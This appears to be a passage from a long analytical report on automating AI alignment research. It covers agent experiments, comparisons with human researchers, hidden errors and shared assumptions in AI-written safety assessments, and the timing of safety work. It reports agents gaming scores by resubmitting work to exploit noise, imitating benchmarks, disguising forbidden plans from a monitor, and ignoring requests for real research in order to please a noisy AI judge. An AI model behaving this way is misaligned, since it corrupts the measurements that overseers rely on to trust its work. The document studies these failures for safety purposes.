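The range of benchmarks also mattered. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. People chose the set of benchmarks, and they had to know in advance which ones would together capture the failure.

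All ten winning methods also lowered the model's scores for following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. A capability check was supposed to reject methods that damaged the model's other abilities, but its tests were small, and it could catch only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues concede that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

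A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents worked on ten kinds of failure at once, and the researchers rejected any version that refused noticeably more harmless requests than the original. The best version to pass this test scored 21.6 out of 100 on a combined measure. The highest score overall was 48.0, more than twice as high, but that version failed the refusal test.

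### An agent working on a stronger model

In most of these experiments, a strong agent retrained a much weaker model. The plan for automated alignment requires weaker models to align stronger ones, and Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks). The unfinished version had been through only some initial alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

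This is the closest thing so far to one step of the chain from Agent 0 to Agent 1, and it went well. But the agent chose its training data using the same audit that produced its final score, and that audit omits many problems that Anthropic's production training has to address. Chen and colleagues say the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do next. People still supplied the audit, whereas agents would help design it at a later step in the chain.

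### The comparison with human researchers

To set a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least one year of experience in technical AI safety and an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to work on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

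The comparison is uneven, mainly because the people could not revise their proposals after the research team implemented them, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could fix whatever had gone wrong. First attempts score badly under the geometric mean, because failing to improve one benchmark makes the total zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An experienced researcher who saw such a result would normally change something and try again.

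The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and these measurements are noisy. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a normal distribution, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value. The people had only 30 ideas in total for seven failures, so they had far fewer chances to get a lucky score. The agents' success on the held-out benchmarks shows that their gains were not merely luck, but we can't tell from it how much of their lead over the human ideas was due to luck.

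For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both had the same core idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. They do not treat it as a direct comparison either. The arrangement makes financial sense, since running the model cost about $4 an hour per agent, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

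A second experiment gives better evidence on whether the agents needed guidance. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and another 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. But even the second group had human ideas to draw on. All the agents could read a survey of the published literature, and on sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a single published approach.

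### Cheating and who detects it

In the August study, Chen and colleagues identified and excluded 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 runs, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer (some runs did more than one). Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three runs for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result.

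The 2.4% figure counts only the cheating caught by the monitor, which was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated openly what they were doing. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this might not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to hide.

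*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) introduces a test called HackBench and finds that current research agents are not good enough at locating the point where an agent games its score, which is a reason to doubt using agents to police each other. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It describes an automated search that repeatedly rewrote the software around a research agent and kept the versions with better grades. When the researchers tried successive versions on 38 programming problems of a kind not used in the selection, the later versions gamed their scores less often, although selecting for grades might have been expected to favour cheating. The researchers could not tell which of the changes was responsible.

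### From measurable problems to the rest

The two Anthropic studies show that agents can already automate much of alignment research when a program can score the results. The agents can propose methods, run experiments and improve on the results for a small fraction of what people cost. Anthropic says this does not make current models "general-purpose alignment scientists", and that the researchers picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. The studies did not test hard-to-supervise tasks, including the overall safety assessment on which the plan depends.

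Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision because they argue that the first kind of work could lead to the second. If agents find a method that lets a weak supervisor train a strong model well in many fields, people could use it to train AI systems on tasks that people judge poorly, with their own imperfect judgements as the weak labels. Anthropic's example is scoping a research project. Agents trained this way could evaluate progress on many other problems that have no clear measure of success.

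The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the method working on tasks where nobody can check the results. Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, and there are none for scoping research projects, so people would have to trust the method because it had worked elsewhere. The best method so far scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and both tasks use yes-or-no questions with known answers. A small language model's mistakes may also be quite unlike the mistakes people make about alignment, in which case a method that corrects for the model's mistakes might do little about people's mistakes.

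In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike considers another approach in case nobody can reliably evaluate research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Models could try a great many ideas, and people could filter the findings and have the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest that a variety of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Replication would catch scores that were high by chance, but it would not reveal that an experiment was measuring the wrong thing, because the wrong measurement would replicate just as well.

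*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the alignment team at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, provides some evidence on less measurable work. It describes three of the team's own projects, in each of which four to six Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours. The most open-ended task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers have absorbed their opinions from Claude. An AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and were resubmitting the same text until it got a high one. The researchers asked for proper research, but the agents kept to their original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different model went much the same way. The team acknowledges that fixing the post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged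 this behaviour.

Another of the projects suggests that agents can do good work without a useful score. The agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The official measure was too easy, and they reached the top of it almost at once. They then devised harder tests and found a method that passed them. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* counts this as by far the most successful of the three projects, and a repeat run produced roughly the same behaviour. Someone still had to verify the work, which became harder as the run went on because the agents described it in increasingly incomprehensible language.

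In ordinary capability research, too, agents tend to pursue a high score and neglect the work behind it. In *Athanor* (October 2026), four agents turned the same four-billion-parameter Qwen model that had served as the strong student into a general assistant. This took 104 hours and about $12,000. Their version scored 48.2 on tests held back from the agents, compared with 47.9 for the version released by Qwen's developers. The agents mostly recombined known methods. They often inspected the format of their training data but rarely checked whether the data was correct.

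People still do much of the work of deciding what to measure. OpenAI wrote in September that its staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without gaming them. *Aligning Autoresearch* studied this kind of design work by having agents create benchmarks with varying amounts of human direction. People still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the ideas. Human ideas had made no difference in the August study, but that study used existing benchmarks.

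## Why errors in AI-written safety research may go unnoticed

Even when agents score well on a good evaluation, someone still has to decide what the scores imply about a system that hasn't been built yet. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could fail at this step even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

Each round of the stepwise plan ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next agent is to be scheming. This estimate can be wrong because some of the studies behind it contain unnoticed errors, or because whoever combines the studies draws a far too confident conclusion, even if every study is correct.

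### From test results to a conclusion

Researchers have to rely on proxies for alignment, such as honesty tests. Suppose a model tells the truth on 99% of test questions. To conclude anything about its behaviour in use, researchers have to make three judgments that are hard to supervise: whether the questions were representative, whether training improved the model's honesty or only its score, and whether the model would still be honest when lying would benefit it and nobody could detect the lie.

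Work that looks routine requires such judgements too. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to build the test environment, interpret a transcript and present the findings. Somebody also has to decide which lines of research deserve resources, and whether together they cover enough of the problem.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note by Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between safe evidence and direct evidence. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may be a poor guide to its effects in people. Giving it to patients is far more informative, but a failure can kill them. Developers who want a commercially productive AI have intermediate options, such as training it to make money in a virtual trading account, then in a real one, and finally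 to raise a company's value by any legal means. Each stage gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but an irresponsible company could probably survive several failures.

Alignment researchers may have no such middle ground. A direct test would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. A safe test would be to ask whether research looks good to human evaluators, but Griffin doubts that it is wise to optimise for that. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so developers also cannot count on watching a system closely once it is in use.

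### Why reviewers may miss the errors

People also misjudge evidence in their own research, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI agents' errors to be harder to spot.

Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10. If training removes exactly the errors they caught, the next batch of work contains 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones. Equally skilled reviewers now catch 18 errors instead of 100, so the work seems much better, but the number they miss has fallen only from 100 to 82. Human researchers also want approval, from referees and funders, but not to the same extent.

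Agents also make mistakes that a person would not. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model taking it. This is trivial to fix, but a reviewer used to human errors may not think to look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could detect a test from features that no reviewer would check.

Copies of a model have the same weights and training data, so if one copy is mistaken, the others probably are too. Human research teams also share textbooks and research fashions, but they differ from one another much more than copies of a model do.

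AI agents can write more research than people can read carefully. More papers will mean more errors, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will catch a smaller share of them. A larger body of evidence is also more likely to contain hidden connections between studies.

Finally, people may be unable to follow an AI's argument. A sound method for aligning superintelligence might rely on concepts people lack, or on rules of thumb that an AI learned from vast amounts of data. This problem applies mainly to later agents. Developers could refuse to rely on any argument they do not understand, but they might have to reject the only available solution.

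Errors spread further once agents design the metrics. In the weak-to-strong experiments, agents were very successful at raising the "performance gap recovered", a metric that people had invented. If an agent invents the next such metric and it has a hidden flaw, the flaw will affect every study that tries to raise that metric.

Bowkis and colleagues say that AI-written alignment research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human research, but they have not measured this. They consider many of the errors in current models' work relatively easy to catch. To get some data, they propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI assistance to look for them.

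### Ten favourable papers and one shared assumption

An assessment can also fail even when every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk of scheming looks very low. But they might all assume the same theory of how agents behave, such as the "persona selection model", an account of why AI assistants might behave like humans. An error in that theory would undermine all ten papers.

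Suppose, for illustration, that before reading the papers an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is scheming, which is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. If each favourable paper halves the odds, ten independent favourable papers divide them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds are then about 0.0004, a probability of about 0.04%, or one in 2,400.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rest on one false assumption, in which case they carry no information. Suppose also that the results do not reveal whether the assumption holds. There is then a 90% chance that the 0.04% figure is right, and a 10% chance that the assessor has learned nothing and should still believe the original 30%:

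0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3%

The risk is about one in 33, more than 70 times as high as the first calculation suggested. More papers of the same kind barely change it:

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% chance of a shared false assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 0.00004% | 3.0% |

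To get well below 3%, researchers have to examine the assumption itself. If they reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk after ten papers would drop to about 0.3%. That could reduce the risk more than any number of further papers, but an agent rewarded for producing favourable results might not choose to examine the assumption.

The true risk could also be higher than 3%, because a false assumption may make favourable results more common. Suppose that when the assumption holds, each paper comes out favourable 80% of the time for a safe agent and 40% of the time for a scheming one, and that when it is false, every paper comes out favourable for both kinds of agent. If all ten papers come out favourable, the assessor should raise their estimate that the assumption is false from 10% to about 60%, because a perfect record is more likely when the tests are too easy to pass.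 The chance of scheming is then about 18%.

In practice, nobody gives the assessor the 10% figure. Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal signals. Others come from the agents' shared training data, the reviewers' shared biases, or concepts that the whole field takes for granted. Comparing papers two at a time may miss these connections, because facts can be independent in pairs but connected as a group. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records both results and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

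The connections can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. Papers that assumed no current model could do this would all stop being convincing as soon as one model learned to do it.

People could simplify the assessment by basing it on a few key papers, but if an agent selects the papers, they have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead run a small number of new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. The developers would score these studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. This would give people much less to read, but if the original conclusions shared a mistake, new studies that captured them accurately would reproduce it.

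Safety engineers already have tools for this kind of evidence. One is the Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each uncertain claim depends on the others. It can prevent the mistake in the ten-paper example, but only if someone has thought of the shared assumption and included it.

### Training on easier tasks

Human approval is unreliable on tasks that are hard to supervise, so developers cannot simply train agents on it. One of two alternatives that Bowkis and colleagues consider is to train agents on related tasks that people can score, and rely on the skill carrying over to the harder ones.

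Developers may want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They cannot easily score such designs, but they can train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are known. To predict them well, the agent may have to learn much about what drives a model's behaviour, and it could use that knowledge to design better experiments. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns only to predict the results of bad tests. It may have become no better at designing experiments, and the developers have no direct way to find out.

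A more optimistic view is that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will eventually produce good judgement everywhere. Models already write well, for example, although nobody can say exactly what makes writing good. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, and so can train models directly on their judgements of it. The success of models at writing is therefore weak evidence of how well they will do on tasks where people's judgement is poor.

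Researchers can at least study how skills carry over between levels of difficulty. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of training an AI on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still check. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard for people to check. Automated researchers could collect a lot of this evidence, but it cannot confirm that skills carry over from checkable to uncheckable problems. Carlsmith adds that the method does not work on a scheming AI.

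Developers can better test an agent's judgement on difficult questions by giving it a real, completed research project whose outcome became known only after the agent's training data ends, and seeing whether it reaches the right conclusion. But the questions that matter most for alignment are about systems more capable than any so far, and no completed project can answer them.

### Scalable oversight

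The second remedy is scalable oversight, a set of methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. Many of these methods split a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a human judge examines only the step that decides the disagreement. The judge does not need to understand the whole of either argument, because each system has a reason to point out the weakest part of the other's.

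When a question is split into smaller ones, some of those remain difficult. An assessor might have to decide how much evidence an experiment on one deliberately misaligned model provides about whether a different, more capable model is scheming. Experts could easily disagree about this, but existing methods assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly. Splitting still helps if every part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

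Combining the answers is also hard. Debate suits deductive arguments, which a judge can settle by finding one false step. But a safety assessment combines many probabilities, and it can be wrong without containing a false step. In the ten-paper example, a judge could correctly approve each paper and still accept an overall figure 70 times too low. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods are not suitable for overall safety assessments, and call for new ones that account for connections between pieces of evidence.

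Developers can also improve human judgement more directly, by training reviewers, asking agents to highlight their most important decisions, or organising structured discussion among experts. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to help but not to be enough.

Researchers can test oversight experimentally up to the level of human experts, since someone has to know the right answer. Carlsmith suggests having one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and measuring how often a judge who knows nothing about the subject picks the true one. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. Carlsmith thinks such experiments would cover much of what the plan needs, since its first goal is research as good as the best people produce. Later agents would exceed that level, and developers would have to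 rely on the methods continuing to work.

### Whether ordinary science already copes

Human researchers share most of these faults. They work from common assumptions, write for reviewers' approval, and disagree about which alignment research is good. Bowkis and colleagues accept that hard-to-supervise tasks produce hidden errors whether people or AI agents do them. Their case against automation therefore depends on agents being worse than people in this respect, which they argue but do not demonstrate.

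Carlsmith argues that someone who reviews a colleague's code may be able to catch innocent bugs but not deliberately hidden ones. The review still works if there is good reason to believe that the colleague is not hiding any. Human research has an advantage because reviewers often have such evidence about people they know, and much less of it about AI systems.

Even if AI-written safety research were as reliable as human research, a developer could act on a wrong assessment from either before anyone corrected it. Automation is therefore not to blame for every error, but human mistakes do not make an AI-written assessment safer to act on. Automation also leaves less time to find mistakes if it speeds up the next deployment as well as the research.

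Defenders of the plan can also argue that science corrects itself, as when physicists gave up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science does this less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test. They add that progress is not steady even where correction works. At any given moment, most alignment research could be wrong, and researchers might be unable to tell.

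The aether theory also did no harm while physicists believed in it, whereas a mistaken safety assessment could lead to a disaster before the next experiment can correct it. If developers wrongly approve a fairly weak agent, however, it will probably misbehave in ways that people notice and survive. Bowkis and colleagues note that misaligned behaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models frequently state their intentions in their written reasoning.

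Self-correction could work for much of the sequence of AI agents if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last and fails in similar ways. Griffin regards this as an important point of disagreement, along with how much we can learn about superhuman models from experiments on today's. If the kind of failure changes suddenly at some level of capability, a long record of correcting small mistakes would give developers confidence that was no longer justified.

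Carlsmith offers a stronger reply, that people can test much alignment research in the ordinary way. Researchers can inspect and alter an AI model's internal workings far more freely than neuroscientists can those of a brain, and they can repeat experiments at computer speed. Many experiments also need less computing power than capability research does. The measured successes of AI systems at research so far support this view, but only for work that a program can score.

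Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help. Companies want AI to develop medicines and business strategies, which are also hard to evaluate, so they will pay for better evaluation methods that alignment researchers could use. But Carlsmith doubts that alignment researchers can count on this, because the methods might arrive too late, or only with much more powerful systems that are more likely to scheme. Mistakes in those other fields also tend to be less serious. Developers can start again after a failed training run, but they "might not get to 'try again'" after a critical flaw in a safety case.

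Testing and formal checking also leave the last judgement to people. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people have to decide whether the assumptions describe the real system. Reviewers can check a problem that an agent reports more easily than its claim that there are no others. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, but is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first human-level AI researcher without major conceptual advances. If so, the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe would affect a small number of judgements, to which people could give most of their attention, though the decision to deploy the system would still depend on them.

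Reviewers who know that AI-written research contains hidden errors could give each paper less weight, but this is not enough protection when many papers share the same assumptions. The main drawback of the discount itself would be slower progress. In the worked example, an assessor might let each paper reduce the odds of scheming by a fifth instead of a half. Ten papers would then leave a risk of about 4%, slightly more cautious than the 3% that allows for a shared false assumption. But agents can write papers quickly, and after forty papers the same assessor would put the risk at about 0.006%, while the correct figure would still be 3%. The assessor therefore has to limit how much confidence papers with the same assumptions can provide together.

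## When postponing safety work is the better choice

The risk of hidden errors is a reason to be wary of leaving safety research to AI, but it does not mean that people should do all of the research now. A chemist who expects AI to transform drug discovery within two years gains little by screening compounds by hand until then, because the new methods will soon do the same work many times over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses drug discovery as an example of work that can wait.

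Alignment researchers have similar reasons to wait. They now study weaker systems and have to guess which findings will carry over to the dangerous ones, which later researchers will be able to examine directly. Later researchers will also have better tools and perhaps a great deal of AI labour. Anthropic's agents, for example, outscored hand-tuned methods for weak-to-strong supervision within days, so a year spent tuning such methods by hand would have achieved little.

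### Work that gains from an early start

The philosopher Toby Ord compared early and later work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2014). His main reason for waiting is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that a different kind mattered more, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much if people did it early.

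Other work is worth more the earlier it happens:

- Correcting a field's direction saves more if it happens before people have put in most of their effort.
- Training and better organisation pay off for as long as people go on using them.
- Recruitment compounds, because new people recruit others. An early hour of it might produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, like the floors of a skyscraper, and extra people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

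Ord guessed that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. Ord was least sure of the argument about sequence, since examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years would be enough. Ord also allowed for some early research on specific risks, to find out whether they are credible and to give a new field academic standing.

Ord's argument depended on having plenty of time. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. AI companies now expect agents to be running all of their research and development by 2027 or 2028. On that schedule, a student who starts a doctorate this year will finish too late to help, so recruitment loses much of its advantage. Specific research is now less likely to be wasted, because the systems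 it is meant for will probably resemble current ones. Sequential research might need a couple of years, which is about all the time that schedule leaves. Ord's reasoning therefore favours direct research much more today than it did in 2014.

The companies' schedule may be wrong. Ord argues in a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should account for this uncertainty when deciding how to divide up the work.

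### An uncertain deadline

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive is a reason to do some safety work early. Suppose it might arrive within 20 years, or 20 to 70 years from now. Many other people will have had time to work on safety if it takes more than 20 years, but only the people already working on it can help if it arrives sooner.

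Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work then does ten times as much good when the total is 100 years as when it is 1,000. To compare work aimed at the two scenarios, Cotton-Barratt multiplies three ratios, using median estimates from researchers at the institute:

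0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The first figure is the probability of early AI divided by that of later AI. The second adjusts for nearsightedness, since people can target their work better when a problem is close. The third is how many times more work the later problem will eventually receive. On these estimates, direct work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable as direct work on the later one, even though the early scenario is much less likely. But the estimates varied widely. The third figure alone ranged from 1.4 to 30, which would change the result from about 0.5 to about 10.

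A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a field 1% larger today will still be 1% larger at the deadline. The benefit of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the calculation gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later scenario. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and weakly favoured more work on early AI.

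More than half of that 20-year window has now passed. Someone who today considered the two scenarios equally likely, and kept the other estimates, would get 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, so both would favour preparing for early AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model of how funders should spread their money over time, also concludes that they should probably spend more now. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.)

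### A rule for one day of research

Suppose a funder can pay for one day of alignment research now, or keep the money and spend it once AI can do the research. Count the value of the day now as 1. The value of waiting depends on three quantities:

- *m* is how many times more research the same money will buy later.
- *p* is the chance that the capability arrives in time and that people use it for safety.
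- *q* is the chance that, if they do, its output is sound and people can recognise that it is.

Waiting is better if *m* × *p* × *q* is greater than 1. With *m* = 20 and *p* = 0.5, the break-even point is a *q* of 0.1. If *q* is 0.3, the product is 3 and the funder should wait. If *q* is 0.05, the product is 0.5 and the funder should pay for the research now.

| Later gain in productivity (*m*), with *p* = 0.5 | Value of waiting if *q* = 0.05 | Value of waiting if *q* = 0.3 | *q* needed to break even |
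| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 15 | 0.02 |

A very large *m* can make up for a low *q*, which is why people who expect enormous numbers of AI researchers find waiting attractive. But the rule is crude, and some factors it omits can reverse the result.

One is diminishing returns. With *m* = 20, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.3, the chance that AI delivers usable research is 0.15. Suppose that if it does, ten times as much work gets done in total, so that, on Cotton-Barratt's assumption, each unit of work adds a tenth as much. A day saved for later is then worth 0.15 × 20 × 0.1 = 0.3, while a day spent now is worth 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 1, or about 0.87. The rule favored waiting by a factor of three, but waiting is now worth only about a third as much as working early, because early research matters most if the AI research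 never comes.

The rule also assigns unsound research a value of zero, but such research may do harm. Suppose there is a further 0.2 chance that the output is unsound and people accept it, and that it then does as much harm as sound output would do good. The value of waiting drops from 3 to 20 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 1, and the funder might as well pay for the research now.

In another respect, the rule undervalues waiting. If the capability fails to arrive, the funder still has the money and can pay people to do the research in the ordinary way. In the case where *q* is 0.05, waiting would become the better choice if the funder could recover slightly more than half of the day's value this way. But that is possible only if people notice the failure while there is still time to do the work, so much of the value of waiting depends on having time in reserve.

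Finally, the rule treats *p* and *q* as fixed, although present work can raise them. If funders save 1,000 days of research for later, each percentage point they add to *q* is worth 1,000 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 100 days of research today. Someone who wants to leave most alignment research to AI therefore has a strong reason to pay now for better ways of checking that research.

### How productive AI has made research so far

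The best evidence on *m* is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index are rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams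 Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident the speed-up is not explained by faster growth in computing power.

METR's factor of two is far below 20. If *m* were 2, waiting would be the better choice only if *p* × *q* were above 0.5, which would take considerable confidence in both. But METR measured how fast a whole company's models improve, which also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take. The cost of an hour of research may have fallen by much more than a factor of two. In the August study of ten alignment failures, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. If their hours are equally useful, a funder already gets almost 40 times as much research per dollar from agents. That comparison leaves out the cost of the experiments and applies only where a program can score the results. For such work *q* is also fairly high, so leaving it to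 AI looks sensible. Nobody has a comparable figure for hard-to-supervise tasks, where *q* is lowest.

The work that people still have to do limits *m*. METR's Thomas Kwa considered this limit after Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that this implies researchers' work sped up by a factor of more than two but far less than eight, because programming is only part of the job and much of the extra code goes into less valuable ideas. Others at METR disagree with the estimate. If people have to do 10% of a project themselves, even instantaneous AI cannot make them more than ten times as productive. To reach an *m* of 20, they have to cut their own share to 5%, including all the checking. They can do that by checking less, but that lowers *q*.

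Outsiders also have trouble verifying such figures. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. In a public report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report.

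Faster research also brings the deadline closer. At twice the pace, progress that would have taken four years takes two. AI agents may get more done in those two years than people would have in four, but anything that runs at human speed, such as training a regulator's staff, has half the time. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

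### Problems that will not wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can leave some problems to an aligned superintelligence, such as those from nanotechnology, which will probably arise late. Alignment is not one of them, because such a system exists only once someone has solved it. They reject the common assumption that everything else can wait because the other problems hardly matter if alignment fails and superintelligence can deal with them if it succeeds. In their view, some problems arise before the superintelligence does, and for others the best opportunity to act comes earlier.

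A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or a company. A later, more capable system could not easily undo this, since the group would control that system too. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger will probably arise before the danger of AI seizing power by itself, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have some power.

Opportunities can close for several reasons. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and countries will probably reach major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant outer space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed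 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, and so agree in advance to share, but once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to make that agreement.

People can sometimes postpone the hazard instead of the safety work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would give people time to consult superintelligence about how to govern space. The equivalent in alignment would be to delay the more dangerous systems while people use weaker ones for research.

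They also list preparations that would bring AI's help sooner or make people more likely to use it. Researchers can gather specialised data and write well-defined questions in advance, and governments can remove procurement rules that keep officials from using advanced AI. These preparations raise *p* in the rule. Events would move so quickly that getting the help even a few months earlier could be very useful.

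### Pausing once the system exists

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* examined these dangers, makes a case for doing much of the safety work very late. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when launching superintelligence would give people alive today the longest expected lives. Waiting makes the launch safer, but meanwhile people die of diseases that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen expected lives as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%.

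When delay is possible, the best launch date depends on how fast safety improves. In Bostrom's simplest model, the risk starts at *R* and declines continuously at a rate *s*, and the best wait in years is

(1/*s*) × ln[*R*(*d*₀ + *s*) / (*d*₀ − *d*₁)]

where *d*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *d*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. A starting risk of 50% gives these results:

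| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

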